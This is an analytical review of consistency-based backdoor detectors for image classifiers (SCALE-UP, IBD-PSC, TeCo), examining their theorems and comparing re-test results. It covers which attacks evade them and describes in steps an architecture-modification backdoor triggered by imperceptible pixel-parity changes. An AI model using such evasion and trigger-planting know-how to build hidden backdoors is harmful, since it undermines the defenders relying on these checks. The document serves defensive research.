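The spread is also informative only if each severity level does comparable damage to clean pictures across corruption types. In Li and colleagues' experiments, noise of 20 cut clean accuracy to 36.4%, while a 40% brightness change left it at 93.4%. If TeCo gave those two the same severity level, many clean pictures would lose their label early under noise but keep it under brightening, and so score as highly as triggered ones.

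## Why would scaling leave a triggered prediction unchanged?

Brightening a picture or enlarging a model's parameters gives the network values that did not occur in training, so one would expect its predictions to change. A model without a backdoor does lose confidence on all pictures, with or without the trigger pattern. But a backdoored model gives the same answer when the trigger is present. Guo and colleagues and Hou and colleagues each prove a theorem about this. There are also informal explanations based on overfitting, a learned shortcut, or training on two goals at once.

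### The SCALE-UP theorem: training pictures as voters

Guo and colleagues replace the network with kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples. They borrow the idea from neural tangent kernel theory, which treats very wide networks as kernel methods. In their version, every training picture votes for its own label, and its vote counts for more the closer it is to the input. The target class's share of the vote for an input $z$ is

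$$\phi_t(z)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N_b/k}K(z,x_i)+\sum_{i=1}^{N_p}K(z,x'_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N_b}K(z,x_i)+\sum_{i=1}^{N_p}K(z,x'_i)},\qquad K(z,x)=e^{-c\lVert z-x\rVert^2}$$

The training set has $N_b$ clean pictures $x_i$ in $k$ classes of equal size and $N_p$ poisoned pictures $x'_i$. The positive constant $c$ sets how quickly a vote loses weight with distance. The first sum in the numerator covers the clean pictures in the target class.

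According to the theorem, as $N_p$ approaches $N_b$, the model assigns the brightened triggered picture $n \cdot x'$ to the target class for every multiplier $n \geq 1$. The proof runs as follows:

1. Ignore the clean pictures of the target class in the numerator. This can only lower the share, so a share of at least half after this step guarantees at least half in reality.
2. Pair each poisoned picture with a clean one that is identical except for the trigger. With equal numbers of both, every picture has a partner.
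3. Show that the brightened input lies closer to the poisoned pictures than to their clean partners. The poisoned pictures then win more than half of the vote.

Only the trigger's pixels matter in the third step, because the two partners agree everywhere else. Let $t$ be the value of a trigger pixel and $x$ the value of the clean training picture at the same place, both between 0 and 1. The brightened input has the value $nt$ there, so its squared distance is $(nt-x)^2$ to the clean picture and $(nt-t)^2$ to the poisoned one. The proof needs the first to exceed the second when summed over the trigger:

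$$\sum\left[(nt-x)^2-(n-1)^2t^2\right]=\sum\left[(t-x)^2+2(n-1)\,t\,(t-x)\right]>0$$

Without brightening, $n = 1$ and only the square remains, which is never negative. For larger $n$, Guo and colleagues assume without argument that the products $t(t-x)$ average to about zero, and drop them.

The assumption fails when the trigger is darker than the picture beneath it. With a trigger pixel of 0.3, a training pixel of 0.8 and a multiplier of 5, the brightened pixel is 1.5, which is 0.7 away from the clean picture and 1.2 away from the poisoned one. The difference in squared distance is 0.49 − 1.44 = −0.95, so the clean picture is closer and the inequality is reversed. The table gives other cases for the same multiplier. In its last column the brightened pixel is capped at 1, as in the real detector.

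| Trigger pixel | Clean training pixel | Squared distance to clean | Squared distance to poisoned | Difference | Difference with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White (1.0) | 0.5 | 20.25 | 16 | 4.25 | 0.25 |
| Grey (0.3) | 0.1 | 1.96 | 1.44 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Grey (0.3) | 0.8 | 0.49 | 1.44 | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Black (0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The difference equals $(t-x)\big((2n-1)t-x\big)$, so at a multiplier of 5 it is negative whenever the training pixel is between one and nine times as bright as the trigger pixel. It is never negative for a white or black trigger. For the random-coloured square in SCALE-UP's opening experiment, the dropped term helps, because $t(t-x)$ averages a positive value, 1/3 − 1/4, if the colours spread evenly over the range and pictures average 0.5. But for a plain grey square of 0.3, the average difference is about −0.38 over pixels with a mean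 of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

The proof leaves out clipping, but the last column shows that this matters less than it might seem. All four differences keep their sign.

### Half the training set

The theorem requires the attacker to have poisoned half of the training set. SCALE-UP used poisoning rates of 5 to 10%, or 9 to 19 clean pictures for every poisoned one. For the poisoned pictures to have half the vote, each would need to weigh 9 to 19 times as much as a clean one on average. That is possible if votes lose weight quickly with distance, but the proof does not show that it happens.

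The target class also doesn't need half the vote to win. With ten classes, it only needs more votes than each of the other nine. If the clean votes were spread evenly over the classes, a few poisoned votes would decide the result. So the conclusion may well hold at 10%, although the theorem does not prove it.

Work on simpler models suggests looking at the strength of the poisoned examples instead of their share of the training data. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear regression model if it is strong enough, meaning that its length exceeds a bound that grows with the number and size of the clean examples. The example points in a random direction, which is nearly perpendicular to the clean data. An attacker can therefore use fewer poisoned examples by making them stronger.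 Images limit this strength, because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values between 0 and 1 and cannot be longer than about 55.

Guo and colleagues say the conclusion also holds when the network overfits the poisoned pictures. Their formula cannot represent overfitting, since it has no trained weights and no training loss. Kernel regression in neural tangent kernel theory adjusts the votes until the training pictures receive their own labels, and the formula omits that step.

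The theorem also defines a triggered image as one with a fixed pattern $t$ applied through a mask. This definition fits BadNets and Blend, although the trigger pixels are completely separate from the other pixels only when the trigger is a solid patch. It does not fit WaNet, which warps the image, or ISSBA, which uses a different pattern for each image. Most of SCALE-UP's advantage over the earlier detectors came from those two attacks.

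Finally, the theorem covers only triggered inputs. A detector also needs clean predictions to change, and the voting model gives no general reason why they should. If the trigger is white, brightening a clean picture whitens its pixels in the trigger's corner, which moves it closer to the poisoned pictures and would shift its prediction towards the target class. If the trigger is black, brightening those pixels moves the picture away from the poisoned ones. At a high enough multiplier, a clean picture and its triggered version may both turn completely white, and every model must then give them the same prediction.

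### The IBD-PSC theorem: the widest cluster wins

Hou and colleagues start from the features, the numbers that a picture produces inside the network. They assume that the features of each class form a round cloud with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and that the rest of the network picks the class whose cloud most probably produced the features. Let cloud $c$ have centre $\Gamma_c$ and width $s_c$. The network then prefers the target class $t$ over class $c$ when

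$$\log\frac{B_t}{B_c}+\frac{\lVert b-\Gamma_c\rVert^2}{2s_c^2}-\frac{\lVert b-\Gamma_t\rVert^2}{2s_t^2}>0$$

where $b$ is the feature vector and the constants $B$ make each distribution add up to 1. When $b$ is very long, the centres hardly matter and the sign depends on the widths alone. If the target class has the widest cloud, it wins everywhere far from the centre.

Suppose there is one feature and two classes. The target class, truck, has its centre at 0 and a width of 2, while the ship class has its centre at 4 and a width of 1. A clean ship with a feature of 4 gets the label "ship". Multiplying the feature by 1.5 moves it to 6 and leaves the label unchanged. Multiplying it by 2.5 moves it to 10, which is six ship widths from the ship centre but only five truck widths from the truck centre, so the label becomes "truck". The label switches when the feature reaches about 8.3. A triggered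 ship already has the label "truck", so enlarging its features doesn't change the label.

In the IBD-PSC theorem, enlarging the scale and shift of one normalisation layer can make the feature vector arbitrarily long, and beyond some length the model assigns every input to the target class. Unlike the SCALE-UP theorem, this also explains what happens to clean inputs, which should end up in the target class.

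The argument requires the target class to have the widest cloud, which Hou and colleagues derive from the backdoor. They assume that the trigger is tiny, so a triggered picture's features equal the clean picture's features plus a small correction. The model must assign these features to the target class whatever the picture was. They conclude that the inequality above must hold for practically every feature vector, which is possible only if $s_t$ is larger than every other width.

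This last step requires too much, because the backdoor needs the inequality to hold only for features that triggered pictures produce. Suppose the truck and ship clouds have equal width and are centred at 0 and 4, and the trigger lowers every feature by 4. Triggered ships then land around 0 and the model classifies them as trucks, so the backdoor works although neither cloud is wider. In this model, enlarging a ship's features never turns it into a truck, so IBD-PSC would detect nothing.

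The assumption of a tiny trigger does not fit the attacks either. Hou and colleagues require the trigger's norm, its length as a vector, to be much smaller than 1 on pictures with values from 0 to 1. They argue that triggers either cover few pixels or change them very little. But a 3-by-3 patch covers 27 colour values, and changing each by the full range gives a norm of √27, or about 5.2, while changing each by half the range gives 2.6. The norm is harder to calculate for BATT, which rotates the whole picture by 16 degrees. If the rotation changed each of the 3,072 values by 0.1, the norm would be about 5.5.

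### What the feature clouds look like

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), a paper on robustness to data poisoning, reports how wide each class's cloud of last-layer input features is in a backdoored CIFAR-10 model whose target is class 0. The clean pictures of class 0 have a spread of 2.2, which is close to the middle of the ten classes. Four other classes are wider, with spreads of 2.3 to 2.6, and five are narrower.

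The same table suggests that the target class's cloud would become narrower if it included triggered pictures, which the model also puts in that class. Triggered pictures form tight groups with spreads of 0.9 to 1.7, and the centres of these groups lie 1.1 to 1.9 from the centre of clean class 0. Combining spread and centre distance puts triggered pictures typically about 1.9 from the clean centre, compared with 2.2 for clean pictures.

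The table also contradicts the claim that the correction is small. The centres of the nine other clean classes lie 5.1 to 6.2 away from the centre of class 0. With the trigger added, they lie 1.1 to 1.8 away. The trigger must therefore have moved the average features of each class by at least 3.6, well over the spread of any class. These figures come from one model and one layer, but the theorem is supposed to hold for every backdoored model and layer.

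The more general idea that a backdoor distorts the clouds has better support. In a well-trained clean network, the features of each class contract towards their centre and the centres spread out evenly, a pattern known as neural collapse. Hou and colleagues use this pattern to describe a clean model. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) compared clean models with models backdoored by small solid patches. The clean models showed the pattern at least as strongly on every measure, and each backdoored model showed it more weakly on at least one. These results are consistent with a backdoor distorting the clouds, but they don't show that the target class has the widest one.

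### Enlarging one layer at a time

Hou and colleagues tested the theorem's main prediction in an appendix. They scaled up a single normalisation layer in a backdoored CIFAR-10 model by factors from 5 to 100,000 and counted how many clean images the model then assigned to the target class. The table gives the percentages for factors of 10 and 100,000.

| Enlarged layer | BadNets | WaNet | BATT | Adap-Patch |
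|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 100 / 100 | 53.5 / 100 | 38.8 / 100 | 0 / 0.44 |
| Layer 5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 2.2 / 100 | 27.4 / 94.2 |
| Layer 15 | 16.3 / 29.0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 89.7 / 96.5 |

Despite the theorem's doubtful assumptions, every clean picture ended up in the target class in eight of the twelve cases, and over 94% did in two more. The other two cases contradict the theorem. Enlarging the first layer 100,000-fold under Adap-Patch sent only 0.44% of clean pictures to the target class, well below the roughly 10% of CIFAR-10 pictures that belong to any given class. Enlarging layer 15 under BadNets, the simplest attack, sent 29% of clean pictures there.

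A larger factor would not have helped, since none of the percentages changed by more than 0.2 points between factors of 1,000 and 100,000. A plausible explanation is that the layers after the enlarged one mostly multiply, add fixed offsets and set negative values to zero. Once the incoming values are thousands of times larger than usual, the offsets become negligible, so doubling the values again doubles all the class scores and doesn't change which is highest. The predicted class still depends on the direction of the feature vector, whereas in the Gaussian model the direction stops mattering and the class with the widest distribution is predicted for every input.

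If this explanation is right, the theorem describes a tendency that a strong backdoor often produces. Many directions lead to the target class because the network has large weights that favour it. Adap-Patch, which aims to evade defences, seems to create fewer such weights in the first layer.

Hou and colleagues introduce the theorem by claiming that, under certain classical assumptions, one can always find a factor that exposes the backdoor in "all attacked models". The experiment shows how much those assumptions matter. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) makes the general point that detecting poisoned training examples is not a well-defined task without assumptions about the data or the attack.

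Hou and colleagues confirm that the detector's setting, a factor of 1.5 on many layers, makes the features entering the last layer longer and more varied, as the theorem's first part requires. The second part, that long features lead to the target class, is less well supported. When they enlarged all twenty layers, no triggered picture passed the threshold under Adap-Patch or the label-consistent attack. If long features always led to the target class, triggered pictures would have kept that prediction, and enlarging more layers could only have helped.

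### Where clean pictures go

The theorem also implies that clean pictures of the target class should look like triggered ones, because enlarging their features should keep them in that class. Hou and colleagues report false positive rates for this class separately, so this implication can be checked.

Under some attacks, IBD-PSC flagged clean pictures from the target class more often than clean pictures from other classes. The rates were 69.2% and 8.2% under WaNet, and 17.2% and 0.6% under ISSBA. Under three other attacks, it flagged clean target-class pictures less often than the others. The rates were 0.2% and 1.9% under BadNets, 0.9% and 6.9% under BATT, and 0.5% and 10.1% under the subnet replacement attack.

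So in these three models the enlargement moved clean pictures out of the target class more reliably than out of other classes. Hou and colleagues saw something similar in individual confidences. The altered models tended to move clean target-class pictures into classes that are harder to learn. Hou and colleagues call this unexpected and leave it for later work.

A factor of 1.5 may not make the features long enough for the theorem to apply, but then the theorem does not describe what happens inside the detector. The simpler explanation for clean pictures is that enlargement damages their features, as it does in a model without a backdoor, which has no target class to attract them.

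### Overfitting

Guo and colleagues informally attribute SCALE-UP's success to overfitting. Strictly, an overfitted model does well on its training pictures and badly on new ones. A backdoor is nearly the opposite, because the trigger works on test pictures the model has never seen. The model has learned the pattern too narrowly, but it responds to that pattern on any background. In another appendix, Guo and colleagues explain a good result on models with several triggers for one class by saying that the models had generalised to the triggers.

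If this explanation is right, a weakly learned backdoor should be hard to detect. The test at a poisoning rate of 0.4% gives only partial support. Guo and colleagues describe the model in that test as not overfitting the trigger, yet detection stayed strong on the triggered pictures that the model assigned to the target class. It weakened only when the triggered pictures assigned to other classes were included.

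The trigger's effect on a particular picture therefore seems to matter more than how well the model has learned the trigger overall. If a weakly backdoored model assigns a triggered picture to the target class, the trigger had a strong effect on that picture, and the prediction stays the same when the picture is brightened.

Overfitting is also the proposed reason SCALE-UP may fail on simple datasets such as GTSRB, where the model overfits clean images too. IBD-PSC averaged an AUROC of 0.969 on GTSRB, so this cannot be a problem for every kind of scaling.

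### Shortcuts

Liu and colleagues' hypothesis that the model learns a shortcut fits the measurements better. A shortcut is an easy feature that predicts the label, so the model can largely ignore other features when the shortcut is present. If a triggered prediction depends only on the trigger, damaging the rest of the image should not change the prediction.

*UNICORN* (2023), which presents a method for reconstructing triggers, tested this almost directly. It took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger and split the activations at one point in the network into those that carry the backdoor and those that serve ordinary classification. It then disturbed the ordinary activations using 100 random clean images and left the backdoor activations unchanged, and the attack success rate was still 95.32%. IBD-PSC relies on roughly the same effect, since enlarging the parameters scrambles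 the evidence about the object while the trigger still decides the label.

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* provides similar evidence. Triggered pictures from all ten classes gathered near the centre of the target class. If the object still had much influence, triggered ships and triggered frogs would have kept much of the distance between clean ships and clean frogs. In eight of the classes, the spread of the triggered pictures was 0.4 to 0.6 times that of the clean pictures. In the two most resistant classes it was 0.8 and 0.9 times as large, so some trace of the object remained in the features.

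The trigger also produces a strong signal. *CatchBackdoor* (2021), another detection method, compared the neurons most activated by 100 clean and 100 triggered examples and found significantly higher activation values when the trigger was present. In the CIFAR-10 model, feature vectors were longer on average for triggered examples than for clean ones, for every class.

Hou and colleagues used two-dimensional t-SNE maps of a BadNets model's last hidden layer to see how scaling changes the features. Clean pictures moved much further than triggered ones under both SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC. Clean pictures moved furthest under IBD-PSC, which may be why it separates the two groups better. t-SNE distorts distances, so the comparison is only suggestive.

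A shortcut explains why damaging the object doesn't change the prediction, but brightening or enlarging the image also changes the trigger. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) helps explain why the prediction can still hold. It argues that when the backdoor fires, the neurons stay within one range of their activation functions, where the network behaves like a linear function. Suppose a neuron that detects the trigger outputs five times the trigger's brightness minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. At a brightness of 0.5, it outputs 1.5. Doubling the brightness raises the output to 4, while lowering the brightness to 0.2 reduces it to 0.

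This simple response is one-sided, as are the experimental results. In the tests by Li and colleagues, darkening a trigger weakened it but brightening did not, and IBD-PSC performed worse when the parameters shrank. The Gaussian clouds explain this asymmetry, because only enlarged features reach the region where the widest cloud determines the prediction. Neither the voting model nor overfitting by itself explains it.

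### Strong triggers and safe distances

A shortcut should also leave triggered inputs far from the boundary between classes. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) gives the mathematics for a linear classifier with two classes. Clean inputs lie around the points $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and a triggered input from the second group lies around $\alpha v - \mu$, where $v$ is the trigger's direction and $\alpha$ its strength. Let $\theta_{\text{ben}}$ be the best classifier for clean data, which in this set-up ignores the trigger's direction. One part of the proof adds a small component to it:

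$$\hat\theta_\alpha=\theta_{\text{ben}}+\alpha^{-1/2}\,v$$

The margin of an input is its score on the target class's side of the boundary. For triggered inputs it averages

$$\alpha^{1/2}\lVert v\rVert^2-\mu^\top\theta_{\text{ben}}-\alpha^{-1/2}\mu^\top v$$

If $v$ has length 1 and the strength is 100, the added component has size 0.1 and contributes 10 to the margin. At a strength of 10,000, it has size 0.01 and contributes 100. As the strength grows, the classifier becomes almost identical to the clean one, while the triggered inputs move further from the boundary and their variation stays bounded. A model can therefore behave normally on clean data and be extremely confident on triggered data, even if the poisoning rate is not near one half.

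This classifier was constructed for the proof, so a trained network may not match it. It also doesn't explain why clean predictions change. In a linear classifier without a fixed offset, multiplying the input by 5 multiplies every score by 5, so no label changes for clean or triggered inputs. The test works on real networks because offsets, activation functions and pixel clipping distort the weaker evidence for an ordinary object. The large margin helps the triggered prediction survive the same distortion.

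### Training on two goals

Liu and colleagues speculate that TeCo's signal comes from training, where the two-part loss makes the model react unusually to corrupted triggered pictures. Their evidence is that as the backdoor loss fell during training, another loss rose. That loss, designed for an attack on TeCo, measures how differently the model reacts to corruption with and without the trigger.

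That correlation is weak evidence about the cause. Early in training, a network responds to every picture in nearly the same way, so its responses to any two groups of pictures differ little. The difference grows as the network learns to tell the groups apart and becomes more confident. The experiment lacked a necessary comparison with a model that learns some other pair of tasks.

The subnet replacement attack gives a better test, at least for IBD-PSC. It uses no poisoned data, so the model never trained on two goals or overfit poisoned images, but IBD-PSC still detected the attack. Stable predictions under scaling therefore do not require the two-part loss. They are consistent with a shortcut, because the attacker builds the replaced neurons to respond to the trigger and push the output towards the target class.

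Attacks whose effect depends on the object in the image are the hardest test for the shortcut account. With an all-to-all backdoor, the model cannot ignore the object, and researchers have failed to find stable predictions, as the account implies. But the effect of a source-specific trigger also depends on the object, and both SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC detected such attacks on CIFAR-10. If the model had to recognise a truck before the trigger could work, damage to the truck should have changed the prediction.

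The attacker trains the model to ignore the trigger on cats and frogs, so the model may instead learn to predict the target label whenever the trigger is present, unless it recognises one of those classes. A damaged truck no longer looks like anything in particular, and the trigger would still work on it. A damaged cat with the trigger might also start to receive the target label, which would be easy to check by running the test on triggered pictures from the classes that the attack spares.

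## Which attacks do the tests miss?

SCALE-UP often misses triggers that cover the whole picture, such as a faint overlay or a slight warp. SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC can both fail on triggers that work only on pictures of certain classes. Evidence of these weaknesses comes mostly from later papers that reran the detectors, and hardly at all from the papers that introduced them.

Most of the re-tests on images come from two papers. Hou and colleagues introduced IBD-PSC in 2024 and also tested SCALE-UP, TeCo and STRIP against thirteen attacks. In October 2025, *TED++* compared a newer detector with SCALE-UP, STRIP and IBD-PSC on nine attacks. Neither team is fully independent, since each was promoting its own detector and some authors overlap. Yiming Li co-wrote the SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC papers, and Leo Yu Zhang and Wei Luo co-wrote the IBD-PSC and TED++ papers.

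### How far two papers can disagree

Four papers tested STRIP on CIFAR-10, so its AUROC scores show how much a result can change when another team repeats the experiment.

| Attack | Guo and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | *TED++* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.989 | 0.790 | 0.931 | 0.641 |
| Input-aware | not tested | 0.283 | 0.962 | 0.987 |
| WaNet | 0.475 | 0.395 | 0.469 | 0.456 |

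The scores for BadNets differ by up to 0.35 between papers, and those for the input-aware attack by up to 0.70. Only the failure on WaNet appears in every paper. A single result, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about a detector.

Part of the variation comes from the strength of the attack. IBD-PSC scored 0.999 against Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10 in its own paper but 0.886 in *TED++*, where the attack success rate was only 87%. When a triggered picture fails to reach the target class, a consistency test has little to detect. If the test set included these failures, a detector that caught every successful attack but did no better than chance on the failed ones would have scored only about 0.87 × 1 + 0.13 × 0.5 = 0.935. On GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, where the same attack succeeded almost every time, IBD-PSC scored 0.971 and 0.999.

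Some figures in Hou and colleagues' tables also need caution. For WaNet on the ImageNet subset, SCALE-UP and STRIP have the same AUROC (0.563) and the same F1 (0.356). Two such different detectors would rarely match on both, so one pair is probably a copying error. Two other pairs, TeCo against Blend on GTSRB (0.917 and 0.913) and STRIP against ISSBA on CIFAR-10 (0.364 and 0.526), are identical to older figures from Liu and colleagues. Hou and colleagues may have taken some baseline figures from the earlier paper, so a close match between the two papers doesn't necessarily confirm a result.

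### Overlays and warps

The next table compares SCALE-UP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 across three papers. The scores from Guo and colleagues are for the version that uses clean images, which Hou and colleagues also ran.

| Attack | Guo and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | *TED++* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| Label-consistent | 0.954 | 0.943 | not tested |
| PhysicalBA | 0.970 | 0.969 | not tested |
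| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.942 | not tested |
| WaNet | 0.925 | 0.672 | 0.725 |
| Blend | not tested | 0.644 | 0.688 |
| Input-aware | not tested | 0.967 | 0.966 |

For four of the five attacks that Guo and Hou both tested, their AUROCs differ by at most 0.011. For WaNet, they differ by 0.25. The 2025 re-test in *TED++* supports the lower figure, with an AUROC of only 0.301 for WaNet on GTSRB.

The experiments differed in several ways. Guo and colleagues trained without random flips and crops and added noisy copies to the test set, whereas Hou and colleagues trained with augmentation. Hou and colleagues also ran SCALE-UP from a popular open-source toolbox but used the official code for STRIP and TeCo. The network matters too, since replacing ResNet with VGG-19 moved some of Guo and colleagues' scores by up to 0.18. But any such general difference should also have shifted the results for BadNets,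 PhysicalBA and ISSBA, so the cause must interact specifically with the warp.

The poisoning rate probably doesn't explain the gap. Hou and colleagues varied it from 2% to 10%, and SCALE-UP's AUROC against WaNet stayed between 0.672 and 0.766. No paper varied the other factors one at a time, so the cause is still unknown.

Guo and colleagues left Blend out of their main experiments, so there is no original result to compare with the re-tests. Detection was poor on CIFAR-10 in both re-tests, and the AUROC was also low on GTSRB (0.622) and the ImageNet subset (0.531).

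Clipping probably contributes. Suppose the attacker mixes in a black-and-white pattern at 20% strength. A pixel with the value 100 becomes 0.8 × 100 = 80 under a black part of the pattern and 80 + 51 = 131 under a white part, so the pattern shows up as a contrast of 51 levels. The table shows how much of this contrast remains after brightening.

| Multiplier | Contrast over a pixel of 100 | Contrast over a pixel of 20 |
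|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 51 |
| 3 | 15 | 153 |
| 5 | 0 | 175 |
| 11 | 0 | 79 |

Blend's pattern disappears over mid-grey areas in four of SCALE-UP's five copies of the image, and survives only in the dark parts. A solid patch with both black and white pixels, like the one BadNets uses, keeps its full contrast. This would explain why SCALE-UP detects BadNets and misses Blend.

However, ISSBA changes pixels much less than Blend does, so clipping should erase its pattern even more easily. SCALE-UP still scored about 0.94 against ISSBA in both papers that tested this combination on CIFAR-10. So whether a pattern survives in the dark areas is only part of the explanation, and how the network responds to the pattern must also matter.

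IBD-PSC does not alter the picture, and it detects both Blend and WaNet on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.998 and 0.984 in its own paper and 0.995 and 0.974 in the re-test. The results on GTSRB were less consistent:

| Attack on GTSRB | AUROC, Hou and colleagues | AUROC, *TED++* | F1, Hou and colleagues | F1, *TED++* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.968 | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| WaNet | 0.986 | 0.886 | 0.973 | 0.916 |
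| Blend | 0.953 | 0.912 | 0.928 | 0.361 |
| Adap-Blend | not tested | 0.864 | not tested | 0.094 |

Adap-Blend is the overlay version of Adap-Patch. Both overlay attacks have a high AUROC but a very low F1 in the re-test, so the score ranks the pictures fairly well but the fixed threshold of 0.9 is poorly set for them. If half of the test pictures carried the trigger, an F1 of 0.361 means IBD-PSC caught at most 44% of the triggered ones, or about 24% if its false positive rate was 10%. A defender who relies on the published threshold would miss most of these inputs, and would not know it without triggered examples to test.

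### Triggers that differ from picture to picture

Older detectors often failed when the trigger varied between images, but the three consistency tests mostly detect such attacks. In experiments by Hou and colleagues on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP, TeCo and IBD-PSC all scored above 0.90 against ISSBA and the input-aware attack. In *TED++*, SCALE-UP scored 0.966 and IBD-PSC scored 1.000 against the input-aware attack.

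The exception is SCALE-UP against the input-aware attack on the ImageNet subset, where its AUROC was 0.322 and its F1 was 0.030. The model's predictions changed more easily on triggered images than on clean ones. No other paper has repeated this test. SCALE-UP detected the same attack easily on CIFAR-10 and fairly easily on GTSRB (AUROC 0.897), so the failure comes from the ImageNet subset or the particular model, not from image-specific triggers in general.

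### Triggers that work only on certain classes

TaCT and SSDT are both source-specific attacks, but TaCT's trigger is fixed and SSDT's varies from picture to picture. The table gives each detector's AUROC, with the 2024 results from Hou and colleagues and the 2025 results from *TED++*.

| Attack and dataset | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaCT, CIFAR-10 (2024) | 0.431 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
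| TaCT, CIFAR-10 (2025) | 0.460 | 0.600 | not tested | 0.834 |
| TaCT, GTSRB (2025) | 0.425 | 0.497 | not tested | 0.488 |
| SSDT, CIFAR-10 (2025) | 0.492 | 0.497 | not tested | 0.485 |
| SSDT, GTSRB (2025) | 0.511 | 0.510 | not tested | 0.531 |
| SSDT, Tiny ImageNet (2025) | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.335 |

Guo and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.971 for SCALE-UP against a source-specific attack on CIFAR-10. Two later papers found an AUROC of about 0.6 against TaCT, which is also source-specific, so the earlier result does not hold for every attack of this type.

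SSDT defeats SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC on every dataset where they were tried. Its success rate was 97% on CIFAR-10, 99% on GTSRB and 92% on Tiny ImageNet, so a weak attack can't explain the misses. TaCT succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

IBD-PSC detected TaCT, a source-specific attack, on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.834 and an F1 of 0.876. On GTSRB its F1 was 0, meaning that no triggered picture scored above the threshold. *TED++* concludes that IBD-PSC cannot detect source-specific attacks, which holds for TaCT on GTSRB but is too strong for CIFAR-10.

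We would expect these failures if the backdoor needs both the trigger and a particular object, such as a truck, because scaling damages the evidence for the truck. If the trigger instead works on every image except those the model recognises as an exempted class, the prediction should survive scaling. Which rule a model learns may depend on how many classes the attacker exempts and how the training images represent them, which could explain why some experiments detect TaCT and others miss it.

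TeCo's perfect score on TaCT comes from one model in one paper. TeCo's corruptions are much milder than an elevenfold brightening, so they may leave the truck recognisable while disturbing the trigger unevenly. Nobody has re-tested TeCo on SSDT.

The TED++ detector did much better. It checks at each layer of the network whether a picture stays close to clean pictures of the predicted class. Its AUROC on SSDT was 0.998 on CIFAR-10, 0.958 on GTSRB and 0.792 on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure probably comes from a small sample, since every AUROC the paper gives for TED++ on that dataset is a multiple of 0.0004, which is what 50 triggered and 50 clean pictures would produce.

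### Backdoors with many target classes

With an all-to-all backdoor, a triggered ship might become a truck and a triggered frog a horse, so the model cannot ignore the object.

This is a serious problem for SCALE-UP. A brightened copy of a frog picture that contains the trigger keeps the label "horse" only if the model still detects both the frog and the trigger. A brightened copy of a clean frog picture keeps its label as long as the model detects the frog. The label of a triggered picture can therefore change for one more reason, so SPC should be no higher for triggered pictures than for clean ones. The same reasoning applies to IBD-PSC.

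TeCo should be affected less. Take an invented example, with severities recorded as before (6 means never):

| Corruption | The object becomes unrecognisable | The trigger stops working | All-to-one label changes | All-to-all label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Fog | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Gaussian noise | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pixelation | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| JPEG compression | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
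| Standard deviation | 0.4 | about 2.4 | about 2.4 | about 1.0 |

In an all-to-one attack, the label depends only on the trigger. In an all-to-all attack, it also depends on the object, so the prediction changes as soon as corruption makes the model miss either one. This lowers the TeCo score of a triggered image from about 2.4 to about 1.0, which is still above the 0.4 of a clean image, so detection is harder but still possible.

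The few available experiments are consistent with this. In tests by Liu and colleagues, TeCo was weaker against all-to-all attacks but still well above chance, while *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* found that the stable predictions IBD-PSC relies on disappeared.

Two other experiments used every class as a target but did not test all-to-all attacks. In Guo and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, each trigger still led to one fixed class, so the model could ignore the object in the image. Hou and colleagues used a separate model for each target class. The attacks in the two re-test papers also had a single target class each, so the papers' averages leave out all-to-all attacks, which the scaling tests can be expected to miss.

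### Backdoors that don't come from the training data

Hou and colleagues report that SCALE-UP reaches an AUROC of only 0.580 against the subnet replacement attack (SRA) on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.933 for TeCo and 0.976 for IBD-PSC. This is the only re-test of SCALE-UP on SRA.

An attacker can also change the architecture. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, added a connection to a trained ResNet-18 that runs from the input straight to the output of the last pooling layer, just before the final classification. The attack works as follows:

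1. The added branch multiplies every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 10,000 and converts the result to a whole number.
2. It counts how many of these numbers are even.
3. If the count exceeds a limit, for example 90% of all pixels, the branch adds a large value to the features and so changes the prediction. Otherwise it adds almost nothing.

To set the trigger, the attacker changes pixels by at most one level until nearly all the numbers are even. For example, a pixel of 65 gives 65/255 × 10,000 ≈ 2,549, which is odd, but changing it to 66 gives about 2,588, which is even. Nobody can see a change this small. An ordinary photograph should have a more balanced mix of even and odd numbers, so the branch stays inactive.

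The attack lowered accuracy from 81% to 73% when the trigger was on one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and to 41% when it was on five. These drops are about what one would expect if the model misclassified every triggered picture. The paper does not report an attack success rate for a chosen target class.

Ma and colleagues tested SCALE-UP on 20 pictures from one class, comparing their SPC with and without the trigger. They found that the two distributions looked much alike and concluded that SCALE-UP struggles to tell the groups apart. The paper gives no AUROC, and 20 pictures from one class are too few to estimate one reliably.

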